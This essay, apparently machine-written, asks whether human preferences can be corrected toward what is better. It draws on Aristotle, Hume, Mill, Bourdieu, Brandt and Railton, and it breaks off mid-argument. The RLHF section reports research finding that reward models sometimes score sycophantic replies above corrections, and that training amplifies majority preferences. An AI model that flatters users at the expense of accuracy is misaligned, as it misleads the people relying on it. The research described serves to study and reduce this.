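# Can human preferences be corrected toward what is actually better?

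## What it means to correct a preference

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher. People's preferences change all the time, usually for neither better nor worse, as when someone tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another. Moral and aesthetic education rests on the idea that people can learn to like what is better. A correction is a change that brings a preference closer to what is better. Companies now train AI systems on what people say they prefer or on what they choose, so the systems may learn any mistakes in those preferences.

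### Liking, choosing and judging good

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer. A revealed preference is what an observer infers they prefer from their choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. The proposal was very influential, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), though most economists did not fully adopt it.

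An example from the same entry shows how choices can mislead. Erna is a dinner guest who can have either the last apple in the basket or nothing for dessert. She is polite, so she takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. An observer would infer from the first choice that Erna prefers no fruit to an apple, and from the second that she prefers an apple to no fruit.

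Asking Erna would help, but even an honest answer can be ambiguous, because "prefer" has several meanings. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes them with everyday examples. His dog prefers ground beef to dry food, meaning that it enjoys the beef more. Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another, meaning that she judged it superior. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which she is choosing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference in the formal sense is just an ordering of two options, which can be read as a disposition to choose, as liking, or as a judgement of which is better all things considered.

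What a person does, what she thinks is better, and what she would enjoy most can all differ in a single evening. A woman gets home tired. She would enjoy a comedy most, but she thinks a documentary a friend recommended would be a better way to spend the time. She watches neither and scrolls through her phone until midnight. The phone's records show a revealed preference for scrolling, and if a researcher asks her the next day what she prefers, she will probably name the documentary. Neither source shows that she would have enjoyed the comedy most.

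Hausman argues that economists should use "preference" to mean the judgement, a ranking based on everything the person considers relevant. He adds that such a ranking takes more thought than comparing enjoyments and leaves more room for mistakes. Educators usually hope for enjoyment as well as sound judgement, but the woman could concede the documentary's merits for years without ever enjoying it.

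### Four ways a preference can be wrong

A preference can rest on a false belief. Suppose a man values a year without cavities at 10, and the nicer taste of a toothpaste without fluoride at 1. If he believes that fluoride does nothing for his teeth, he prefers the toothpaste without it by 1. Then he learns that fluoride raises his chance of a year without cavities from 50% to 80%. The fluoride is now worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to him, so he prefers the toothpaste with fluoride by 2. His preference has reversed, although he cares about the same things as before. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a general model of this kind in 1977, in which the values of the possible outcomes stay fixed and new information changes only the probabilities that weight them. In the same year, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that even addiction and fashion can be explained without a change in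 underlying preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry doubts that models of changing belief can cover every case.

People also choose by mistake. A diner who wants the salad might point at the wrong line of the menu and order soup. Hausman calls this a "blunder in execution". Weakness of will, when someone chooses against their own better judgement, is a similar case. Only the diner's choice needs correcting, not their ranking of the dishes. But it is hard for an observer to tell from behaviour alone whether someone who orders soup preferred it or made an error.

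A person's preferences can also conflict with each other. The encyclopedia's example is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. Preferences can conflict across time, as when someone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. A preference can also conflict with a preference about preferences, as when a smoker would prefer not to prefer smoking.

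Inconsistency shows that something is wrong, but not which preference to change. The collector can make her cyclic preferences consistent by reversing any one of the three, but each reversal ranks a different stamp first. If one of the stamps really is the best, only one of the reversals puts it at the top.

Finally, a person may want something that is not worth wanting. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses a philosophical example of someone who sacrifices health and relationships to spend a lifetime counting the blades of grass in a field. This person may know all the facts, count accurately, and want nothing that conflicts with counting, so if they are making a mistake, it is in what they want.

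The last charge is the disputed one because a critic who calls the grass counter mistaken needs a standard that the counter may not share. In the other cases, facts about teeth settle the toothpaste question, the diner's own intention shows that pointing at the soup was a slip, and the collector's own preferences are inconsistent with one another. David Hume held that reason alone can never oppose a passion, and his followers conclude that we can rationally criticise a preference only when it depends on a false belief or is inconsistent with others. They often add that a belief that does not match the world is mistaken, whereas a person whose desire does not match the world tries to change the world.

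Others, including Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen, hold in various ways that being rational includes choosing worthwhile aims. Gabriel notes that even those who accept this agree little about which aims qualify. Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by appealing to second-order preferences like the smoker's. That works for the smoker, but it gives no grounds for criticising a grass counter who is glad to be one. More information may not help either, since on Hume's view a fully informed and efficient person can pursue any end, including self-harm.

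The dispute matters because much of education concerns what people aim for and enjoy. When a music teacher tries to correct a pupil's taste, the teacher usually thinks that the pupil loves the lesser song, and rarely that the pupil holds false beliefs about it or put it on by accident.

### How AI training uses preferences

Developers of language models, the programs behind chat assistants, use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn people's preferences into numbers. The method predates chat assistants. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the clip they preferred from each. RLHF is no longer the only option, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside training on the judgements of other AI models and training on automatic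 checks. Automatic checks suit mathematics and code but cannot grade advice or poems.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that became standard. They first had a language model imitate answers written by people. The feedback part then took three steps:

1. Annotators, the people who rate or compare outputs for training, compared the model's answers. About 40 contractors did this work, and each ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.
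2. The researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs. This is a learned function that gives every answer a score, such that answers people preferred tend to score higher.
3. They trained the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The annotators preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

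Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who use the name "preferentism" for the view that values, rationality and AI alignment are all matters of satisfying preferences, class direct comparisons like these as stated preferences. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry or logistic model, connects them to scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

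If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change any prediction. The scores therefore rank answers without showing whether any of them is good.

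Suppose that 100 annotators compare A and B, and 70 of them prefer A. The scores fit best when the formula gives 70%, which happens when r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference is the same whether the 70 chose A because it was more accurate or because it flattered the person who asked, since the formula doesn't include their reasons. It is also the same whether 70 people are certain that they prefer A or all 100 waver and each pick A seven times in ten.

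Other comparisons can help distinguish between the two explanations. If annotators choose accuracy over flattery in thousands of other pairs, a good reward model will learn that pattern, and it will learn the reverse just as readily if they favor flattery.

Training on the scores can then exaggerate the majority's preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works from the ideal result of this step, in which each answer's earlier probability is multiplied by exp(β × score) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A larger β means that training favors high-scoring answers more strongly. If A and B are the only possible answers and start out equally likely, then with β = 1 the trained model gives A 70% of the time. With β = 3 it gives A about 93% of the time and B only about 7%, although three in ten annotators preferred B.

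Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy, is a realistic worry here. Shapira and colleagues looked for its source in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, and used these models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The correcting replies had the higher average score for most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30–40% of them.

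Flattery is probably not the usual explanation for a 70% majority, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people in three large sets of human comparisons preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

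The three datasets also differ in what people were asked to do. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users, who may simply pick the answer they like. Community Alignment was designed to study people's values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its annotators may judge more deliberately. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The people and the prompts also differed, so the task alone may not explain this gap. Still, Chatbot Arena may record something close to what people like, and Community Alignment something close to what they judge to be good, even though both are called preference data.

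The right correction for the 70% depends on the error behind their preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. If the annotator believed the answer, learning the facts would correct the preference. If theannotator slipped, clearer instructions or more time might prevent the mistake. An annotator who knows that A is flattery and wants flattery has made neither mistake. Whether there is anything to correct in that case is the same question that the grass counter raised.

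Agreement among annotators does not show that they are right. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers said they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, not with human values in general. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that shared working conditions can bias annotators in the same direction, and a check for agreement will miss this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to test the finished system on the same people, because success shows only that the system fits its raters, not that their ratings capture what matters.

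Teachers face a similar difficulty. A pupil who starts to praise the better song may have come to love it, or may have learned what the teacher likes to hear. We therefore need evidence on whether people can come to like what is actually better, and on how anyone could tell if they did.

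## The philosophical case that liking can be educated

### Learning by practice

Aristotle holds that people learn what to enjoy, mostly by practice. He agrees with Plato that the right upbringing teaches children to take pleasure and pain in the things they should. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he treats the pleasure or pain that comes with an action as a sign of the person's character. Suppose two people each refuse a third glass of wine. One is glad to stop, and the other spends the rest of the evening wishing for the glass. An observer would infer the same preference from both refusals, but on Aristotle's view only the first person is temperate.

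In *Book 10* Aristotle explains why practice has to come before argument. Most people, he says, live by their emotions and avoid wrongdoing only from fear of punishment. They have no concept of what is noble and truly pleasant, because they have never tasted it, so they would not recognise what a lecture on generosity describes. He compares the student's soul to earth, which needs preparation before seed will grow in it. Law and custom prepare it by making children behave well before they understand why, and restraint stops being painful once it is customary. Adults have to keep practising too.

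Repeating generous acts could easily make someone act generously more reliably, but it is harder to see how it could make them like generosity. *Aristotle on Learning to be Good* (Burnyeat, 1980) gave the answer from which most later scholars start. Suppose a parent tells a child that it is just to share her toys. The child believes this on trust, as she would believe what her parents told her about the capital of France. With guidance and repeated practice, she comes to enjoy sharing, and only then, on Burnyeat's reading, has she learned for herself that it is just. On this view, learning that an act is valuable in itself means coming to love it for that value, and people enjoy what they love. She still can't explain why sharing is just. She learns that later, through the kind of reasoning Aristotle offered in his lectures to people who already enjoyed acting well.

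If this is right, enjoyment is a way of finding something out, and people who have never enjoyed sharing are missing evidence about it.

Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, rejects this reading and argues that beginners do not get the pleasure that is supposed to teach them, because their feelings are still wrong. A miser who gives away the right amount of money feels the loss, and a frightened soldier who holds his position does not enjoy it. Even virtuous people often find good acts painful, as Aristotle concedes about courage. Staysa (2023), in *Aristotle’s Political Science and the Training in Pleasures and Pains*, cites Aristotle's comparison with boxers, who enjoy winning but not the blows they take on the way.

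Curzer also thinks Burnyeat has the order backwards. The pleasure Burnyeat describes comes from doing a just act because it is just. Anyone who feels it already chooses justice for its own sake, so they cannot have learned to do so through that pleasure. Staysa reports a similar objection from Sarah Broadie and Marta Jimenez. Curzer thinks people learn through pain instead. They first behave well to avoid punishment. Later they feel ashamed of bad acts even when nobody punishes them, and later still they regret their bad acts and then their bad feelings.

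The objection is strong against the idea that beginners enjoy good acts on balance, but weaker against the idea that they take some pleasure in them. A child who mostly minds giving up a toy may also feel a little pleasure at her friend's delight, and this could give her a first hint of what sharing is worth. The painful route has its own problem, because shame can make a miser hand over money without making him like generosity. Explanation may help on either route. Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, argues that practice and teaching can happen together, because Aristotle expects practice to continue into adulthood. For example, a parent could point out the friend's delight while the child is still sulking about the toy.

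Training can instil bad tastes as well as good ones. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle praises Sparta as almost the only city whose lawgiver paid attention to upbringing, yet in the *Politics* he complains that Spartan training brutalised children. A young Spartan presumably enjoyed what Sparta had taught him to enjoy. His pleasure was a sign that the training had worked, but not that it had improved him. Aristotle's standard is the good person, who sees correctly what is fine and pleasant, but we can use that standard only if we can tell who the good person is.

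### A standard for taste

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) takes up the same problem for the arts. It begins with two beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that all tastes are equal, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. If a thousand people have different opinions about the height of a mountain, only one opinion can be right, but if a poem gives them different feelings, none of the feelings is false. The other is that some writers are better than others, which hardly anyone doubts in particular cases. Hume says that whoever ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, as Milton's equal might as well say that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He thinks it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, as the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison.

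Hume's solution is to look for defects in the person who has the feeling. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and he still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. Hume infers that people are alike enough for certain qualities to please them generally, and that critics can work out rules of art by observing which ones do. The rules have no other authority, so if readers really enjoy the parts of Ariosto's poems that critics call faults, those parts are not faults. But when a work with a long record of pleasing people leaves someone cold, Hume suspects the reader, just as we would distrust the palate of a man with a fever.

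The reader may lack delicacy, which Hume explains with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume remarks that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as good if the barrel had stayed full, but they would have had a harder time proving it.

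The rules of art do the job of the key when critics disagree. Hume describes how to use them on a bad critic:

1. Show him a rule.
2. Illustrate it with works whose effect he feels himself.
3. Show that the same rule applies to the passage that left him unmoved.

He then has to conclude that he has missed something. A teacher could do the same with a pupil who loves how a pop song delays its last chorus, by pointing out where Haydn delays the return of a theme.

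However, the key proves only that there was iron and leather in the wine, not that they made it worse, and some drinkers might like the tang. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) distinguishes perceiving the qualities in a work from responding to them with the appropriate feeling, and a critic must do both. The key tests only perception. Each kinsman also missed what the other tasted, which is a reason to consult more than one judge.

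Delicacy is one of five marks by which Hume defines a true judge, a critic whose verdict can serve as a standard:

- Delicacy lets a critic notice small ingredients in a mixture and feel their effect.
- Practice makes impressions clearer. Hume recommends going over an important work more than once, because the first reading is hurried and confused.
- Comparison teaches a critic how much praise a work deserves. The crudest painting has some lustre, and people who have seen nothing better will admire it.
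- Freedom from prejudice means setting aside friendship or enmity with the author and taking up the point of view of the intended audience.
- Good sense is needed to see how the parts of a work fit together and how well they serve its purpose.

Few people have all five. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of those who do.

Anyone can practise and compare, so on this account taste is at least partly teachable. Hume adds that many people who see little in a work by themselves can enjoy a fine touch once someone points it out. Preferences that come from inexperience or prejudice can be corrected, but he still expects favourites to differ with age and temperament, and he considers those differences blameless. A reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age.

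### Finding the judges

Critics of Hume have long accused him of arguing in a circle. Windsor quotes Peter Kivy's version of the charge, in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those who have the five marks, and critics who have the five marks are those who approve good works. If this were Hume's whole account, a group of poets could praise one another's poems and cite the praise as proof of their delicacy.

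Some of the circularity is easy to avoid. Without first deciding which works are good, we can find out whether a critic reasons well, whether he has a grudge against the author, and how many operas he has heard. Delicacy is harder to check, because its usual sign is a quick response to beauty, and we were hoping that delicate critics would tell us what is beautiful.

Windsor thinks the test of time solves the problem. If a work has pleased very different people for centuries, we have grounds to call it good without consulting the true judges. Critics can draw rules from such works and use those rules to test who has delicacy. The people who pass can then judge new works, much as a technician checks a balance with known weights before weighing anything unknown.

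This answers the logical charge, but two practical difficulties remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that many recent readers find a regress in the argument, while earlier readers found it circular. To apply the five marks, we have to judge whether a critic has made the right comparisons, which is itself an evaluation. A critic who has compared four thousand pop songs, for example, may still not have made the right ones. Commentators also disagree about whether the true judges are real people or imaginary perfect ones. Real critics have biases and sometimes disagree, and nobody can consult imaginary ones.

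The other difficulty is that if critics and teachers choose which works later generations read, the works that survive are not an independent test of critics' judgment. Homer, for example, pleased readers in eighteenth-century London partly because their schoolmasters had taught them Greek from his poems.

### What a contented listener stands to gain

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why anyone else should care what the true judges enjoy, even if we could find them. *On the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2015) describes a man called Oliver who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet. He is content with his taste until he meets an ideal critic, who tells him that a perfected taste would give him access to all the aesthetic value in the world.

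According to *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010), Levinson's answer is that we care because we expect to get more aesthetic pleasure by following such critics. Jeffrey Wieand, by contrast, doubted that people can change their taste very much, and thought that we learn from the standard what sort of people we are. On his view, Oliver would learn that his taste is poor in much the way that people learn they are short. On Levinson's view, Oliver has a reason to improve his taste, provided that it can change and that he would enjoy himself more if it did.

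Finer discrimination doesn't guarantee more enjoyment. The 2010 essay gives the example of women with four kinds of colour receptor instead of three. They can distinguish shades that look identical to other people, so an area that others see as evenly coloured may look to them like a patchwork of clashing colours. Hume admits that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner and his friends. He thinks a delicate taste for beauty is always desirable, but he also says that greatly inferior work is painful to people who know the best.

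Suppose an evening of Radiohead gives Oliver 6 units of enjoyment and an evening of Mozart gives him 3. If he spends 100 evenings learning to appreciate Mozart instead of listening to Radiohead, he gives up 300 units. Afterward, Mozart gives him 8 units and Radiohead only 4. He now gets 2 units more per evening than the 6 he used to get from Radiohead, so he makes up the loss after another 150 evenings. If his enjoyment of Mozart had risen only to 6, he would never have made it up.

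Riggle thinks that moving away from his favourite works could also damage Oliver's bond with them, since they are part of his life much as his friends are. Riggle quotes the American painter Charles Burchfield, who wrote that the countryside around his home was all the beauty he wished for and that he did not envy the Italians their skies. Levinson himself worried that people with perfected taste would lose their individuality because they would all prefer the same works. According to Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, Levinson's main reply was that they could still have different favourites among works of equal value. Riggle doubts that individuality is what matters here, since people are usually delighted to meet someone who loves the same songs.

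Oliver's attachment to Radiohead is a good reason for him to keep listening, but it is not evidence that Radiohead is better than Mozart, just as loving a friend is not evidence that the friend is better than other people. Oliver could accept the critic's ranking of the music and still turn down the training.

The arithmetic also has a problem, because the 6 for Radiohead comes from Oliver before his training and the 8 for Mozart comes from him afterwards. Comparing them assumes that he uses the same scale both times, and only someone who has known both pleasures seems able to check that.

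### Judges who know both pleasures

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. He was answering the complaint that a philosophy based on pleasure is fit only for pigs. Mill held that if all or almost all of these people decidedly prefer one pleasure, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable one. If they would also accept more discontent to have it, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is higher in quality too.

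Mill believed that people who know both kinds of pleasure choose a life that uses their higher faculties. This is why he thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. If the fool disagreed, Mill argued, it was because he knew only his own side of the question. When people who knew both kinds of pleasure disagreed, Mill accepted the majority's judgment.

The judges must be equally able to enjoy both pleasures, but education may leave few people who can. Hume says that only someone used to superior beauties would call the tune of a common ballad harsh. Suppose twenty years of opera have spoiled a critic's enjoyment of ballads. He prefers opera, but he is comparing it with ballads as he hears them now. Even if he remembers loving them, he can't hear them as he did then.

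Mill considers people who are enthusiastic about poetry when young but drop it for easier pleasures in middle age. Since they have known both, their choice seems to count against poetry. Mill replies that it doesn't, because they have lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, which he compares to a tender plant that dies easily without nourishment. But by the same reasoning, an opera critic who has lost the capacity to enjoy ballads should be disqualified from judging opera against ballads.

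That leaves people who can still enjoy both kinds of pleasure, such as a professor of literature who loves detective novels. Her evidence is better than the opera critic's, but it may not support Mill's conclusion. She probably reads *Middlemarch* on some evenings and a murder mystery on others. If she had to give up one kind of book for life, she might well keep novels like *Middlemarch*, and this would count in their favour. But that preference is weaker than refusing to exchange them for any amount of the other kind. Some later philosophers appeal instead to an ideal adviser, a better informed and more rational version of the person choosing, but this adviser would also need to know what both pleasures are like.

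### Wanting what one cannot yet value

Even a perfect panel of Mill's judges could only tell a beginner that other people had found the effort worthwhile. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard asks what reason the beginner herself could have for making that effort. One of her main examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. If she took it for an easy grade or to impress her friends, her reason would be clear but unrelated to the value of the music, and if she already loved the music for its own sake, she would have little need for the class.

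Callard answers that the student has a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a better reason to come. She has an inkling that there is more in the music than she can hear. An inkling is rarely enough to get anyone through a long symphony, so she adds motives she already has, such as the grade or some chocolate she promises herself for staying awake. She knows that these are not the right reasons to listen. Unlike a classmate who only ever wanted the grade, she would think she had failed if she were still listening for the chocolate at the end of the course.

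This account helps with the dispute about Aristotle. Curzer's learners need a motive other than enjoyment, and Burnyeat's critics ask how learners can pursue a value before they grasp it. The chocolate keeps the music student motivated, and her partial grasp of the value guides her. Unlike Aristotle's pupils, though, she chose the training herself, and young children may lack even a partial grasp of the value.

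Callard also responds to a puzzle from L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul argued that some experiences, such as having a child, change what people value in ways they cannot foresee, so people cannot choose these experiences by predicting how much they will like the result. Callard replies that people seldom acquire values all at once. The student learns a little from each piece she hears, which helps her choose the next one.

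A recruit to a cult could go through a very similar process. She starts with an inkling that the leader's teachings are profound, feels that her doubts are a failing, works on them, and ends up a believer. Callard can say that the recruit has not learned to appreciate a value, because there was none to appreciate. But the process may feel the same to the recruit as it does to the student, so we need another way to tell the two apart. Callard also has little to offer a listener who, unlike Oliver, has no sense of missing anything. Such a person has no proleptic reason to change, and Levinson's question still applies.

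### Taste as a mark of class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu would have traced the student's inkling to her society. In *Distinction* (1979) he argued that what a society calls good taste is the taste of its ruling class. Children absorb their families' tastes much as they absorb an accent, and schools reward those who have absorbed the ruling class's tastes. People who lack these tastes often accept that their own are inferior, which helps to keep them in a lower social position. On this view, a person's love of Bach reflects their background and is no evidence that the music is good.

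Bourdieu drew on surveys of about 1,200 people in France between 1963 and 1968. For instance, respondents chose their favourites from a list of musical works and said which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. University teachers and artists were especially likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Very few manual workers chose it, but they often chose *The Blue Danube*. Workers thought a sunset would make a beautiful photograph, and highly educated people were more willing to say the same of cabbages.

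Bourdieu and the statistician Salah Bouhedja also used correspondence analysis, which maps answers so that those often given by the same people lie close together. Within the upper class, the map separated the tastes of teachers and artists from those of business owners, who had more money but less education.

Hume could accept all of these findings. Practice and comparison take time, money and teachers, so he would expect educated people to have more of his five marks of a good critic. He would also expect taste to correlate more strongly with schooling than with wealth. Bourdieu expects the same, because he treats education as a kind of capital. A survey of who likes what therefore cannot distinguish people who hear more in Bach from people who have learned that they are supposed to like him.

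*The Blue Danube* itself is better evidence for Bourdieu. Brahms admired the waltz, but Bourdieu lists it among the classical works that had lost standing by becoming popular, even though the notes had not changed. Hume might reply that florid beauties please at first and then pall, and that most people have heard this waltz too often. We could decide between them by finding people who have heard it a hundred times without knowing who else likes it. They should be tired of it if Hume is right, but like it as much as ever if it lost standing only because of who else liked it.

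The best reply to Bourdieu is that the origin of a taste does not determine whether it is good. People who can do calculus also tend to come from educated families, and nobody concludes that calculus is only a marker of class. But judgments about art can rarely be checked against an answer key, as calculus problems can. The closest substitutes are to hide the works' names and reputations from the judges, or to train people chosen at random and see whether they come to like good works more and bad works less. Experiments on exposure to art have begun to test this.

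Bourdieu's theory is a bigger problem for the test of time. If the ruling class decides what schools teach, a work may last for centuries because that class kept approving of it. Windsor's defence of Hume therefore depends on works that lasted for some other reason. One is *The Pilgrim's Progress* by Bunyan, whom Hume thought obviously inferior to Addison. Ordinary readers kept buying it while polite critics looked down on it, and eventually the critics changed their minds. In the 1850s the historian Thomas Macaulay remarked that it was perhaps the only book on which the educated minority had come over to the opinion of the common people. Lasting popularity can therefore change a class's opinion of a work, though if Macaulay was right, this had hardly ever happened.

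## What a corrected preference is measured against

When educated readers came to like *The Pilgrim's Progress*, either they corrected a mistake or their taste merely drifted towards everyone else's. To tell which, we need to know what makes one preference better than another. Philosophers have mostly given one of two answers. One is that the better preference is the one a person would have under ideal conditions, for instance if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. The other is that some things are better than others regardless of what anyone would prefer.

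The first answer allows that people can be mistaken without holding them to a standard they might not share. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with three cases that show its appeal. He is thirsty and wants to drink what is in a glass, until he learns that it is poison. He wants to see a man hanged, until he learns that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. He is tempted to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard, but the temptation weakens when he learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case a single fact improves a desire. Full-information theories extend this to all the facts, and Loeb thinks we should reject them.

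### Desires that survive the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt gave an early version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to replace "good" with "rational to desire", and he proposed to identify rational desires by a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988) describes the procedure in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. The person gathers the accepted science of her day, other facts that public evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Then she vividly and repeatedly pictures every item that could affect the desire. The desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational if it disappears.

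Adrian Piper's *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 they will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. Because this person already knows the fact, Brandt's procedure adds only vividness and repetition. They keep imagining the fear they will feel at 60 until doing so no longer changes their wish to start smoking.

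Brandt wanted desires to be corrected by facts and logic alone. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, lists the influences Brandt ruled out, including other people's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and even relaxation techniques, because any of them could bring in somebody's values. Most teaching breaks these rules. Callard's music student promises herself chocolate, hopes for a good grade and probably has a teacher who calls the slow movement beautiful. If she comes to love the symphony, Brandt's procedure did not produce that love, but the love could still pass his test if it survived the procedure afterwards. Piper points out that the procedure is not value-neutral, since it favours thinking over feeling and self-scrutiny over spontaneity, but considers this unobjectionable.

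The test is also easy to pass. Sennett describes a person who eats compulsively while fully aware of the danger. No further fact could change the desire, so it is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt had already written that people learn some desires so firmly in early life that nothing will extinguish them, and he accepted that these count as rational. Sennett suggests a third class, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that the facts do not change. Many tastes would belong there, since it is hard to think of a fact about Haydn that would make someone stop preferring a pop song to his music.

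### What a better informed self would advise

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines a person, A, and A+, who is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, and no faults of reasoning. On his account, A's good depends on what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's place, not on what A+ wants for himself. Railton's rough summary of a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

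His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. The informed Lonnie knows this. He also knows how unpleasant the actual Lonnie would find clear liquids, and weighs that against the consequences of staying dehydrated. He would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

The compulsive eater's craving passes Brandt's test because it persists no matter what facts he learns. But it fails Railton's test if his informed self would still feel the craving and want to be rid of it, much as a smoker may wish he did not want to smoke.

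Brandt's test can also reject a desire that Railton's accepts. Someone halfway through a detective novel wants to find out who the murderer is. If she had all the facts, including the name, she would lose that desire, so it seems to fail Brandt's test. Railton noticed that a fully informed person has no use for more information, which is one reason he asks what a fully informed version of a person would want for her actual self. The reader's informed self knows how the novel ends and can still want her to read on.

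Nobody can consult A+, but Railton thought people could get closer to A+'s advice by trial and error. Lonnie gives in and drinks the milk, and feels worse. Then he passes a shop with a 7-Up sign, buys several bottles because the brand reminds him of home, and wakes up the next morning much better. After a few more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, and he may never know why. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. It resembles Aristotle's training by practice more than Brandt's procedure, because Lonnie's liking changes before he has any reasons. Railton concedes that the mechanism is unreliable. Many people never have the experience that would correct them, and cultures that pass on what earlier generations learned can also instil wants that conflict with people's interests.

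Railton's formula identifies what is good for a particular person, and he allowed that some people may be built in such a way that unappealing things are essential to their flourishing. If someone has philistine tastes, Railton would rather say that the things they like have little aesthetic value than deny that those things could be good for them. Oliver's informed self might therefore tell him to stay with Radiohead, and the critic who ranks Mozart higher could still be right.

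### Whether one mind could hold every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. An essay on the forum LessWrong, which a contributor called crazy88 co-wrote, sets out four of his objections, starting with the one known as "too many voices". A person's outlook changes with age, so she has many informed selves, and they may disagree. Take a woman who could become either a touring musician or a doctor, and let three of her informed selves score the two lives:

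| Informed self | Touring | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| At 25 | 10 | 6 |
| At 45 | 5 | 8 |
| At 65 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 21 |

Medicine wins if each self counts equally. If the 25-year-old counts double, because she is the one who has to choose, touring wins by 29 to 27. The idea of full information doesn't determine which weights to use, or whether a score of 10 at age 25 means the same as a 10 at 65. But this objection applies only where the informed selves disagree, and they would all tell her not to drink Loeb's glass of poison.

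Sobel also objects that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. The opera critic discussed earlier, who can no longer hear ballads as he once did, has the same difficulty. An adviser who lived the lives one after another would bring the habits of each into the next. Sobel therefore considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting another and remembers them all at the end. But remembering a monk's contentment after also living as a gambler may be very unlike being a contented monk, and suddenly remembering thousands of lives might drive the adviser mad.

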